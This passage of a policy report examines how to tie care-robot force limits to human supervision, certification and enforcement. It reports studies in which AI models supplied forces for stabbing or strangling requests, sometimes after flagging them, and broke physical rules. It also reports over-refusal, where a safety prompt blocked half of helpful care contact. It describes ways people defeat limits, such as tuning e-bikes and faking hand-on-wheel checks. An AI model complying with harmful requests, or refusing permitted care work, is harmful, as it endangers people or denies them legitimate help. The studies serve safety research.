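That defence is true but proves little. The incidents would not change the 82% figure because nobody was hurt, though a car driving past road workers could easily have hit one. Daniele Pucci, the chief executive of Generative Bionics, similarly distinguishes humanoids that are clever on average from those that are safe in the worst case. But human drivers also stray into work zones, so the incidents do not prove that a driver would have done better.

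California's current arrangement looks much like a coupling. Waymo's cars may run empty on city streets, but on freeways, where the company is still testing, a trained specialist sits behind the wheel. The DMV imposed this restriction because the cars kept failing in one kind of situation, not because of speed as such. It will lift the restriction if Waymo shows that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A regulator could treat a lifting robot the same way, by requiring a carer until the maker has good evidence that the robot performs a particular task reliably.

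Cars are an imperfect guide to robots, though. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that general-purpose robots have to interpret open-ended instructions and handle objects whose properties they don't know in advance.

### Reflex and permission

Automatic braking does not determine whether a car is allowed on a road. In the freeway incidents, the cars hit nothing, but they did not respond properly when road workers had closed one road and police were holding back traffic on another.

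Automatic protection can limit what happens when a robot touches someone, but it cannot establish that the robot should be touching them. For example, a robot might lift the wrong resident very gently, with every force reading within its limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that dependable control cannot determine whether a goal is appropriate or authorised.

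The division of labour should follow from how much time there is and what information the decision requires. For the care-home lift, it might look like this:

| Decision | Time available | Who or what should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to lift this resident now | Minutes | The carer |
| How to limit the force of a bump | Milliseconds | Padding, speed limits and joint controllers |
| How to respond to a slip or loss of balance | Under a second or so | The robot's onboard controller |
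| Whether a frightened resident wants to stop | Seconds | The resident or the carer, while the robot holds still |
| Whether to continue after an unexpected stop | Minutes, if the robot can hold its load | The carer |

Automatic limits protect people better than human control when danger develops quickly, sensors can detect it, and the right response is nearly always the same. Human control works better if the response depends on something the robot cannot measure, such as whether a resident who goes quiet is relaxed or in pain. People should usually handle recovery too. If a robot presses too hard on someone's arm, it may be able to detect that the force has returned to normal, but a carer has to check the arm for injury.

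So it may be best to tie force to human control mainly when someone authorises a task. A more forceful task would need a more qualified person to authorise it, and someone close enough to take over if it went wrong. The automatic limits would apply at every tier. The carer in the room would still be useful, but nobody would rely on them to catch a falling resident.

Permission has to depend on the situation as well as the command. A lift that was harmless in the morning can be dangerous in the afternoon if the resident has since hurt a hip. A standing authorisation to "lift residents on this ward" would not account for the injury, but a carer who authorises each lift at the bedside might notice it.

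### Can the model give itself permission?

Asking a carer each time takes up the carer's time, so a manufacturer might prefer to let the AI model judge which contact is acceptable. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) tested a simple version of this in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*. They asked three vision-language models, which take images and text, to produce forces for a robot to apply to a person's body. Then they repeated the requests with a safeguard added to the prompt. The safeguard was Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction, and an instruction to stop if an answer might break that law.

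In Xie, Rice and Correll's first case study, the models planned a *wrench*, a set of six numbers that specifies the force and torque to apply in each direction. The three helpful requests were to set a dislocated wrist, make the first incision in stomach surgery and massage a neck. The three harmful ones were to break a wrist, stab a man and strangle a neck. The researchers ran 1,800 queries, using five prompts of varying complexity, and counted a response as harmful or helpful if the planned wrench exceeded a set size.

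The second study covered how hard a gripper should squeeze. It had 360 queries, four helpful tasks and two harmful ones. The helpful tasks included gently checking a swollen wrist for fractures, and one harmful task was to suffocate someone gradually. In this study, any force above zero counted.

| Case study | Type of request | Forces supplied without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
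| Planning a wrench | Harmful | 53% | 19% |
| Planning a wrench | Helpful | 50% | 38% |
| Choosing a grasp force | Harmful | 67% | 1.7% |
| Choosing a grasp force | Helpful | 91% | 45% |

In both studies, the safeguard blocked harmful contact more often than helpful contact, but it also blocked a lot of helpful contact. It blocked almost all the harmful grasps and half of the helpful ones. In wrench planning, it blocked about a quarter of the helpful requests and still let through roughly one in five harmful ones.

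Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused every harmful grasp without the safeguard, so adding it prevented no more of them, but it cut the model's helpful grasps from 73% to zero. GPT 4.1 Mini kept all of its helpful grasps with the safeguard. This suggests that a better model or safeguard could avoid much of the trade-off.

In wrench planning, the models flagged 71% of the harmful requests but still supplied a force in 42% of the flagged cases. All the cases where a model flagged a request and then supplied a force came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is a good reason to enforce refusals in separate software that can stop the arm.

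The study only counted the forces that models proposed, and it treated a proposal to set a wrist as helpful whether or not it would have worked. Xie and colleagues deliberately chose a simple safeguard and left more complex ones to later work. The models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Xie and colleagues expect the underlying problem to last, however, because care work often involves contact that could hurt someone if done slightly differently. They give the example of night-time care for older people, where adjusting a wrist or massaging a neck is common.

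A fixed force limit would not solve this problem, because it would allow both a massage and a slow suffocation if they used the same force. A carer can easily tell the two apart. The study did not test human approval, so it cannot show that a carer would have made better decisions over a long shift, and people who approve the same request many times a day may stop checking it. But it does suggest that prompting a model to be careful is a poor substitute for human approval.

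A lifting robot could combine automatic limits with human control by giving each permission its own force limits. Until a carer authorised a lift, the arm would stay within the low limits suited to carrying tea. Authorisation would raise the limits only for supporting the back and thighs, not for the head and neck, and would expire once the resident was safely in the chair. If the carer approved the lift out of habit and the sling was twisted, the automatic limits would still apply, though they might only make the injury less severe.

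## Can anyone verify that a robot's force matches its human control?

The match between a robot's force and its human control can be verified only in part. Engineers can measure how hard a robot presses during a fixed task and certify the electronics that signal it to stop, but they cannot yet certify that a walking robot will stop safely. There is also little evidence on whether AI models stay within force limits, or whether people who approve risky actions judge them well.

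A rule that ties force to control depends on all of these. A lifting robot with an accurate force limit would still be dangerous if its stop button made it drop the resident.

### Measuring the force

To measure contact force, a tester drives the robot into an instrument that stands in for part of the body. The instrument usually has a force sensor behind a spring about as stiff as that body part, with a soft pad in front to imitate flesh. A pressure-sensitive film shows how the force spreads. The tester compares the peak force in the first half-second with the transient limit, and the force that remains after that with the quasi-static limit.

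An instrument bolted to a table cannot recoil, so it measures the force that a trapped hand would experience. By the contact formula, the arm in the earlier worked example would press about five times as hard on a fixed hand as on a free one at the same speed. For a chest, which is much heavier, the difference is only 17%. To find the force on a free hand, testers therefore have to correct the reading or mount the instrument so that it can move.

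The result also depends on the robot's load, posture and tool. An arm with 26 kg of moving parts has an estimated effective mass of 13 kg when its gripper is empty and 23 kg when it carries a 10 kg load. At the same speed, the loaded arm hits a fixed instrument a third harder. Posture can matter even more, because an almost straight arm has a much higher effective mass when it pushes along its length than when it swings sideways.

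Changing the tool may not change the force reading. A gripper pressing with 100 N gives the same reading with its flat side as with its corner, and only the film shows the difference in pressure.

For a factory arm that repeats one program, a tester can list the places where it might hit someone and measure the contact force at each, but there is no such list for a robot that plans its own movements. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about hazard analysis, which usually starts from a fixed set of functions. Chen, Li and colleagues used a language model to expand 48 situations into 365 hazard scenarios. If each scenario required a contact test in three postures with three loads, a tester would need 3,285 measurements.

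Testing the part that enforces the limit is more practical. If a separate controller caps force and speed regardless of the AI model's commands, a tester can disconnect the model and send the controller the most dangerous commands possible. The tester can then concentrate on the worst postures and the heaviest load, without guessing what the model might do.

Some proposals set force criteria that a tester could measure. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) describes a draft method for certifying healthcare robots one task at a time. In its example, a robot moves a patient between a bed and a wheelchair. It must respond within 200 milliseconds if the force differs from its plan by more than 15%, and must stop if an unexpected force exceeds 50 N.

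These criteria suit a slow squeeze better than a collision. In the earlier example, the force on a chest peaked after about 33 milliseconds, so a robot could meet the 200-millisecond requirement without reducing the peak force. The two thresholds are also hard to reconcile for heavy loads. Lifting a 60 kg patient takes almost 600 N, so a 15% deviation is about 90 N, well above the 50 N at which the robot should already have stopped.

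### Does the AI model keep to its limits?

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. In one part, AI models received a picture and a rule about a robot's body, then had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. For example, a robot might be able to lift up to 10 kg with one arm and up to 20 kg with both. A model broke the rule if it pointed to even one forbidden object.

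Across 164 tasks, the violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. With so few tasks, the true value of even the lowest rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 46%. The best-performing models made the most mistakes with rules about the shape and type of the gripper.

The models were much better at recognising danger in general. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. Accuracy was lower on video, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5, which matters because a robot has to recognise danger through its cameras.

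ASIMOV-2.0 does not measure force. Its pictures were AI-generated, the models only pointed at them, and no robot moved. A robot whose model correctly rejects a 25 kg box might still squeeze someone's wrist too hard.

Training can reduce the violations. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 more examples, it had the lowest violation rate of the models they compared. However, they produced these examples the same way as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on a real robot.

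Newer models seem to follow safety constraints better, but it is hard to tell by how much. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, as Google DeepMind's safest robotics model at following safety constraints. The model can also trigger a safe stop when someone comes too close. Its model card reports "significant gains" in following safety instructions (Google DeepMind, 2026). Parada's announcement gives no violation rates, so it doesn't show whether the model would pass the 15% threshold that Eide and Holt propose for robots near care-home residents.

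The July release also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, the benchmark that threshold applies to. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is unsure. These abilities matter more for human control than pointing at pictures. Sample size would still be a problem, because a model with a 14% violation rate on a 164-task test would pass even though its true rate could be as high as 20%.

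Tests on real robots are less encouraging. In September 2026, a group called Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robotics model, MolmoAct2, control two-armed robots and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the researchers divided the trials evenly among models and tasks, that model refused the task every time. The refusal count does not show how often the robots completed the other tasks or how much force they used.

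Even a model that follows commands very reliably would be only part of the protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes an approach in which the model reasons about safety and triggers separate low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. A tester has to check that the model triggers these systems at the right time and that they then work.

### What happens after someone presses stop?

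A stop button on an ordinary factory arm can cut the power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines what replaces cutting the power when a robot has to balance. The Siemens team built a 3 m by 1.5 m work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried a small cube between two points.

A light curtain, which detects anyone crossing its beams, guarded the open side. If someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sent a stop command over a wireless link. The robot's own software then had to bring it to a balanced standstill.

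Engineers already know how to certify the parts outside the robot. In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, the whole stop chain, including two monitored switches that cut the power, has an estimated 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous operation. The humanoid has no such switches and relies on its balancing software, whose failure rate nobody has established. The onboard computer that receives the stop command is also not safety-rated. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim a safety rating for the complete system.

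Most of the stopping time also falls within the uncertified part:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects someone | 11 ms |
| The safety controller reads the signal and responds | 19–50 ms |
| The wireless link carries the command | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms if the link fails |
| The robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, including the normal wireless delay. If the link fails and the robot has to wait the full 192 milliseconds before it reacts, the total is almost 1.3 seconds. In 1.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 m, more than the shorter side of the cell. The robot may be walking towards them at the same time.

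The stopping time depends partly on where the robot is in its stride. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Stopping too abruptly could make it fall. A tester therefore has to try stops at different points in the stride, and the safety distance has to allow for the slowest of them.

In 12 trials, the team cut communication using four methods, and the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. That is encouraging, but the team left full measurements of stopping distance and reliability to a later study.

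A humanoid's standstill is also safe only while its software, sensors and motors work. Ding and colleagues describe other research on a monitor that learns to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes while it still can. This could prevent some falls, but the monitor produces a probability, which is not enough to certify the stop.

### When permission ends halfway through a task

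An *exit state* is the condition a robot ends up in after it loses permission to continue. Standing still is often a good choice, but stopping quickly can be dangerous. In one scenario that Chen and colleagues generated, a robot is delivering hot soup when a child runs past. An emergency stop avoids the collision but spills the soup on the child.

The best way to stop depends on the space available. A robot moving at 1 m/s that stops within 10 cm decelerates at 5 m/s², which would tilt the surface of the soup it carries by roughly 27 degrees. Stopping over half a metre reduces the tilt to about 6 degrees but takes 40 cm more room. The *ARGOS* software used a language model to generate a requirement that limits deceleration whenever the robot carries something hot. The requirement is reasonable to test, but nobody has tried it with real soup.

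A patient transfer needs a different exit at each stage. The table gives a possible set.

| When permission ends | Exit | What a test should show |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot touches the patient | Back away | It avoids the patient and the carer |
| While the bed still supports most of the patient's weight | Lower the patient back onto the bed | It does not trap an arm or twist the sling |
| While the patient is in the air | Hold still, then lower to the nearest safe surface | It can hold the patient until a carer arrives |
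| Just above the wheelchair | Finish lowering | It can complete the last few centimetres without new permission |

*CRAB-H* handles some of these cases badly. The robot must get the patient's consent before it starts and again at each new phase. If the answer is missing or unclear, it must stop and ask for human review. This works while the patient is on the bed, but a patient who stops responding in mid-air would be left hanging there. The draft also forbids the robot to complete a transfer once it detects instability, even if the wheelchair is the nearest safe place. Eide and Holt do require a qualified care worker to be present throughout, who could help the patient down.

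The right way to end a lift also depends on why permission ended. If the patient objects, the robot can still use all its sensors to lower them gently. If its force sensor has failed, it may be unable to measure how hard it is pressing on the way down. If an incident triggers a LEA-1 suspension during a lift, the robot's software should block new lifts but still lower the patient safely.

Software cannot always return a robot to an earlier safe state. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mobile robot arm with separate software that checked its actions against rules, monitored them and intervened when necessary. The software recovered from 90.7% of the failures that the researchers introduced, but returning the robot to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3% of the time, and some actions could not be reversed at all. If the supervising software itself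 fails, the design halts everything, which the researchers acknowledge could cause problems in time-critical work.

### Testing the person who approves

The same simulation tested human approval in a limited sense. Some risky actions required a person's permission in an environment that the robot shared with people. The software blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. When Qin and colleagues removed the approval step, all of those requests went ahead.

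The researchers generated the approvals at random, so no human made any of these decisions. Their experiment shows that the software waits for approval, but not whether a person would approve the right actions. They also ran it entirely in simulation.

Another result shows that approving actions beforehand is not enough. Two comparison systems that only checked actions before they began intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, the same as the full system, but detected none of the problems that arose during an action. The full system detected 61.3% of these problems overall. It detected 68.8% of cases of excessive force and 24.8% of cases where a person came too close.

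These detection rates come from a simulation, so they don't show how well real sensors would perform. The chance of detecting a problem depended on a sensitivity setting for each environment, and the software ignored nearby people unless the setting was high enough. At maximum sensitivity, it detected 96.4% of all problems. On a real robot, higher sensitivity would probably also cause more false alarms.

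To test human judgment, an employer would have to measure how often people reject bad requests. This takes a long time if bad requests are rare. At the earlier example's rate of one bad request every five shifts, the employer would need 150 shifts to see 30. Even if carers rejected all 30, they might still miss almost 10% of bad requests in the long run.

The employer could speed this up by planting fake errors, such as a request to lift the wrong resident, with the robot set to stay still whatever the carer answers. But carers who see errors more often may pay closer attention than usual, which could hide the habitual approval the test is meant to detect. A few planted errors spread over several months would give a more realistic result than a day of drills.

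Certification also depends on human judgment, because some qualities can't be measured physically. *CRAB-H* uses independent evaluators and measures their agreement with a statistic called *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For safety-critical abilities, the lower end of kappa's 95% confidence interval must be at least 0.80. In an example on preserving patients' dignity, two evaluators reach a kappa of only 0.58, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.75. The paper presents this figure as hypothetical in one place and as a pilot result in another.

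When evaluators cannot agree on a quality, *CRAB-H* removes it from the robot's certification and requires a human to supervise it instead. This is useful because weaker evidence leads to more oversight. But if trained evaluators cannot agree on whether a transfer preserved someone's dignity, a busy carer may not judge it reliably either.

### How much evidence is enough?

A clean record can be weaker evidence than it looks. If a robot has the same chance of failure, p, in every transfer, its chance of completing n transfers without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 transfers, that chance is 5% when p is 13.9%. So 20 clean transfers rule out a failure rate above about 14% with 95% confidence, but the rate could still be 10%.

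*CRAB-H* requires 20 complete trials for its force test. Eide and Holt give the same 14% figure and call 20 trials a "minimum pilot threshold, not a validated guarantee". Their caution is justified, because in a care home with 24 transfers a day, a 14% failure rate would mean more than three failures a day. *CRAB-H* also requires fewer than one unnecessary interruption per 100 trials, which 20 trials cannot establish.

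For events that occur over time, such as interventions, the calculation uses hours instead of trials. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This equals 5% when λT is about 3, so the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/T.

| Clean record | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 stops after a communication failure, as in the humanoid study | 22% failures |
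| 15 simulated losses of balance, the *CRAB-H* minimum | 18% missed |
| 20 patient transfers, the *CRAB-H* minimum | 14% failures |
| 30 simulated signs of distress, the *CRAB-H* minimum | 10% missed |
| 299 patient transfers | 1% failures |
| 400 hours without an intervention | 0.75 interventions per 100 hours |
| 1,200 hours without an intervention | 0.25 interventions per 100 hours |

LEA-1's 400-hour trial is too short to show that a robot meets the scheme's target of at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, even if the robot needs none during the trial. Showing this would require 1,200 hours without an intervention, which would take 300 days at four hours a day.

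If the one intervention that LEA-1 allows occurs, the upper limit rises to about 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the target. Proving that the robot meets the target would then take about 1,900 hours. A robot that averaged 0.75 interventions per 100 hours would still have a 20% chance of passing. If its owner could start a new 400-hour trial after each failure, it would have about a two-in-three chance of passing within five attempts. A robot that exactly met the target would fail its first trial about a quarter of the time.

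The 400-hour trial is still useful. It would catch most robots that are much worse than the target, and staff would learn what goes wrong in their own building. But a regulator should not treat a pass as proof of the stated rate.

Measuring the rate of serious injuries takes far more data than measuring the rate of interventions, because serious injuries should be much rarer. To show with 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures someone in fewer than one in 10,000 lifts, its maker would need about 30,000 lifts without such an injury. One care home with 24 lifts a day would take almost three and a half years to reach that number, while 50 similar homes could reach it in 25 days.

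LEA-1's separate trials for each robot and site make it difficult to pool results. Such trials make sense for finding problems specific to a site, such as a narrow doorway or residents with unusual needs. To assess rare injuries, however, regulators would have to combine results from many sites and check that the robots, residents and staffing were similar enough to compare.

### Why a good result expires

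All these calculations assume that the robot stays the same. If its software changes every month and each change resets the count, a robot working four hours a day gets only about 120 hours on each version. A month with no interventions would only put an upper bound of 2.5 interventions per 100 hours on the rate, ten times the LEA-1 target. The robot could be in use for years without anyone gathering enough evidence that it meets the target.

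AI models can change much faster than anyone can test them this way. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. In the ASIMOV-2.0 experiment, training on 200 examples made a model better at following physical limits. A similar number of badly chosen examples might make another model worse.

LEA-1's automatic suspensions would not catch such a change at once. Suppose an update raises the rate to one intervention per 100 hours. The limit is one in 400 hours, so the second intervention would break it, after 200 hours on average. At four hours a day, the robot would work for an average of 50 days before its record showed the problem.

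Testers could save time by keeping separate records for each part of the robot. If an update changes only the AI model, earlier tests of an independent force limiter can remain valid, as long as the model cannot change the limiter's settings. Testers would have to restart tests of the model's behaviour. If the robot learns on site, testers could freeze a copy of the software for each round of tests, but the results would apply only to that copy.

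Hardware changes can also make a test result out of date. Padding wears down, sensors drift and owners replace tools. A new gripper would require new tests of both the contact pressure and the AI model, since the best models in ASIMOV-2.0 made the most mistakes in cases involving grippers.

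## Can the link be enforced once robots are in use?

Test results describe a robot as it was on the day of the test. A torque limit built into the motors will probably still be there years later, but the number of carers on duty depends on what the employer decides each day. Regulators can therefore enforce limits on force much more easily than requirements for human control.

### Who can break the link

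Suppose the lifting robot leaves the factory with a speed limit, a padded gripper and a manual that requires a carer at every lift. At least five parties could undo these safeguards.

An update from the manufacturer could raise the arm's top speed from 0.25 to 0.35 m/s. This would almost double its kinetic energy, and the care home might not notice. European law requires a new safety assessment after a "substantial modification", but under the Machinery Regulation a change counts as one only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A manufacturer that had planned the faster speed could therefore rely on its original assessment, which is reasonable only if that assessment covered the higher speed.

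The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, has a similar test. Prighter's *Recital 39* says a software update is substantial if it changes the product's purpose in a way the maker had not foreseen, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the cybersecurity risk. The details are still missing for the AI Act. The EU's AI Office was working on guidelines about substantial modification in June, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

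The *integrator*, the company that installs the robot and fits its tools, could replace the padded gripper with a narrow one that concentrates the same force on a tenth of the area. Under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, as Fabrico's *EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* warns maintenance teams. But a change counts as substantial only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and also requires either new protective devices that affect the safety controls or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The integrator could argue that the new gripper requires neither.

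An employer can break the link without altering the robot, by giving the carer a second corridor to cover. Product law does little to prevent this. In July 2026, the EU also softened the AI Act's duty on employers to ensure staff understand the AI they use. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the Commission and member states must now "support and facilitate" AI literacy training, and that individual organisations have less to prove.

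A private owner has even more freedom. The Machinery Regulation does not treat people as manufacturers if they modify their own machine for their own, non-professional use. From 11 December 2027, someone who modifies a product will have a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act only if they also supply it to others, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 22 CRA*.

An intruder who gets in through the remote channel could break the link between force and supervision by raising the force limit and sending a false signal that a supervisor is watching.

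### What each safeguard can catch

| Means of enforcement | What it can prevent or catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit fixed in hardware | Excess force after a bad update or an intrusion | Harm below the limit, a physical rebuild, an absent carer |
| Limit in protected software | Unsafe commands from the AI model, casual tampering | False sensor readings, changes by anyone with the right access |
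| Tamper-evident log | Unauthorised changes, missing approvals | Anything the robot cannot sense or nobody reads |
| Automatic loss of permission | Recorded incidents, expired approvals | Incidents that staff do not report |
| Inspection | Wrong tools, worn padding, too few staff that day | What happens on other days |
| Operator licensing | Untrained operators | Trained operators who are tired or have too much to do |
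| Liability and insurance | Carelessness that leads to a provable injury | Near misses, companies that cannot pay |
| Recall or disabling by the vendor | Faults shared by a whole model, misuse the vendor knows about | Hidden misuse, robots whose vendor has closed |

A hardware limit is the hardest to bypass, but it has to be high enough for the heaviest job, so software has to set lower limits for lighter work. If that software is separate from the AI model and accepts only updates that the maker has cryptographically signed, a carer or a casual hacker cannot easily change it, although the maker still can.

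A log is *tamper-evident* if each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that deleting or altering an entry leaves a fingerprint that no longer matches. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to record interventions in their software. They must also keep a record of new versions of safety software for five years, and data on the software's safety decisions for one year. Perlo and colleagues criticised the AI Act for setting a different minimum of six months. The two periods may yet match for machinery once the Commission has written its AI requirements.

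Even a perfect log would not show whether the carer was paying attention. It could record that someone pressed "approve" at 3.12 a.m., but that person might have been looking at a phone.

A machine can enforce part of a staffing rule by operating only when a person is present. The lifting robot could run only while a carer wearing a badge is within two metres, or only while the carer holds down a control. Drivers have defeated similar checks in cars. Tesla's driver-assistance system checked for a hand on the steering wheel, and a company sold a clip-on weight, the Autopilot Buddy, that imitated one. US regulators ordered the company to stop selling it in 2018. A badge taped to a bed frame would defeat the robot's check in the same way, so a control that someone must hold down is better, although it occupies one of the carer's hands.

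Licensing happens before anyone uses the robot. Pilots of autonomous and other high-risk drones in Europe must pass theoretical and practical courses, as Perlo and colleagues describe, but national authorities often accept a pilot's own declaration that a flight poses little threat to people nearby. Care homes could just as easily declare their own staffing levels, and an inspector would need the shift rota and the robot's log to check the declaration.

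### When users or makers remove a limit

Riders have been bypassing the speed limits on electric bicycles for years. In the European Union, an ordinary e-bike may have a motor of up to 250 watts that stops helping the rider at 25 km/h. The speed is usually measured by a sensor at the wheel. A cheap device can intercept the sensor's signal and report half the true speed, so the motor keeps helping up to 50 km/h. At that speed, the bike and rider have four times the kinetic energy they have at 25 km/h. The limit in the software is unchanged, and the motor still stops when the reported speed reaches 25 km/h.

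A robot's force limit has the same weakness if it depends on a setting that users can change. Many arms estimate contact force by subtracting the expected weight of the tool and load from what they measure at their joints, so entering the wrong weight makes the estimate wrong.

Makers and governments have both tried to curb e-bike tuning. In 2020 Bosch, which makes e-bike motors, introduced software that detects implausible speed signals and reduces the motor's help. After repeated detections, the owner has to take the bike to a dealer. France made tampering a crime, with fines of up to €30,000. Dutch police put suspect bikes on a roadside roller bench and measure how fast the motor drives them, which works however the rider evaded the limit. An inspector could test robots in a similar way with a force gauge, at least for simple contacts.

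One drone maker removed a limit it had built into its own products. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, began adding geofencing in 2013 to keep its drones away from places such as airports. In January 2025, it replaced most of its US no-fly zones with warnings that pilots can dismiss, after a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier. An update to the flight app extended the change to drones that people already owned. DJI pointed out that US regulators did not require geofencing and said the operator bears final responsibility.

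Flying in restricted airspace was still illegal, so on paper nothing had become more dangerous. But the protection now depended on each pilot's judgement instead of the machine blocking the flight. A robot maker could make the same change by letting a robot lift without a carer and only displaying the message "carer recommended". If regulators want to rely on a voluntary limit, they need to make it compulsory before the maker has a reason to drop it.

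### RAND's doubts about bans and inspections

Vermeer and colleagues expect some of the evasion to come from law-abiding companies, which could design robots that comply with a ban's strict definition but sidestep its purpose. They draw on the long debate about banning autonomous weapons, where definitions have caused the same difficulty.

Suppose a law required a live supervisor for any robot that "lifts" people. A manufacturer could sell one that "steadies" them as they stand up, with an arm strong enough to carry most of their weight. Or if the law applied above 50 N, a company might sell a robot set to 49 N and later offer a software update that raises the limit. A rule based on what the robot can physically do would prevent the second trick, but it would also require a supervisor for a strong robot that only carries laundry. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by listing both physical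 limits and prohibited tasks, though someone will probably still find a gap.

Vermeer and colleagues think that rogue actors may deliberately build robots that break the rules, and that audits and inspections may be hard to scale up to the number of robots likely to be in use. If a country had a million robots and each needed a two-hour inspection every year, it would need more than 1,300 inspectors, each spending 1,500 hours a year on inspections.

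Inspecting a random sample would be far cheaper. By the same calculation as for clean test records, if inspectors found no illegal changes in 299 randomly chosen robots of one model, they could be 95% confident that owners had illegally altered fewer than 1% of them. In a fleet of a million, that could still leave almost 10,000 altered robots. A regulator could therefore use sampling to check whether a model has a widespread problem, but not to find most of the individual offenders.

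Inspection works less well for staffing, because an employer can bring in extra carers for it. The robot's log could help. If a home reports one carer on duty but the log records 14 lifts on two floors in the same hour, inspectors have good reason to visit.

The expected fine also has to exceed what an employer saves by breaking the rule. If inspectors catch an understaffed home once every ten years on average, the fine must be more than ten times the yearly saving. In the United States, the maximum federal workplace-safety fine for a wilful or repeated violation was $165,514 in 2025. At that detection rate, one such fine would cancel out a saving of only about $16,600 a year, less than the cost of a night-shift carer.

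### Switching robots off from a distance

A vendor can act on thousands of robots remotely. The Policing Project proposes requiring vendors of police robots to be able to disable or "claw back" a robot, or one of its features, if a police agency uses it in a way that violates the law or the terms of service. For example, a vendor could turn off face recognition while leaving the robot able to inspect a suspected bomb.

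However, clawback works only if the vendor finds out about the violation and is willing to act against its own customer. The Policing Project also wants officials such as state attorneys general to carry out routine audits, and robots to record operators' commands automatically. For enforcement, it suggests either letting people sue over the harm or creating an independent oversight body with power to redress it. An independent body would be better placed to stop dangerous use before anyone gets hurt, but a right to sue does not depend on a regulator's budget or willingness to act.

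A clawback channel that lets the vendor disable every robot could let an intruder do the same. A possible solution is to use the wired charging stations that Vermeer and colleagues suggest for updates. Each robot could have a permission to operate that lasts 24 hours and renews when the robot charges. A vendor or regulator could then withdraw a robot from service by refusing the renewal, without sending a live command. This would be too slow for an emergency but would avoid switching off a robot in the middle of a lift.

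A robot that needs its vendor's approval also stops working if the vendor closes. In December 2024, Embodied told owners of Moxie, its robot for children, that it was shutting down and that the robot would lose its main functions when its cloud service ended. If someone relies on a robot to help them get out of bed, regulators would have to decide in advance who takes over renewing its approval.

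### Current powers and penalties

The European Union leaves most penalties to its member states. The Machinery Regulation requires these penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and they may include criminal penalties for serious violations. Member states had until 20 October 2026 to notify the Commission of their penalty rules, according to IBF Solutions' list of corrected dates. National authorities can also order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous machine.

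The AI Act sets much larger fines for breaking its high-risk rules, up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. But most of these rules no longer apply directly to machinery, so a maker of robot arms will mainly face the national penalties.

The Irish standards body NSAI explains that, from 20 January 2027, six categories of high-risk machinery will need an outside inspection before sale in Europe, even if the maker follows a recognised standard. It attributes this partly to developments in AI. Machines lawfully on the market before that date stay lawful. A care home that bought a mobile robot in December 2026 could therefore use it for years, even if the robot lacks the supervisory function that newer ones must have.

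In the *United States*, enforcement depends on who uses the robot. Workplace inspectors can fine employers, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of household robots and civil penalties of up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations. The FCC, which usually regulates radio equipment, has acted most broadly against robots. In July 2026, it barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from getting the approval that most electronic devices need before sale, citing the government's concern that someone could spy on Americans through the robots or "remotely commandeer" them (FCC, 2026).

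The ban carries strong penalties. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* lists fines, orders to stop, seizure of equipment and possible criminal prosecution. But the ban depends on where a robot was made, not on how hard it can hit someone, so it covers a 3 kg networked robot from abroad but not a 100 kg domestic one. It also doesn't affect robots that people already own or models approved earlier.

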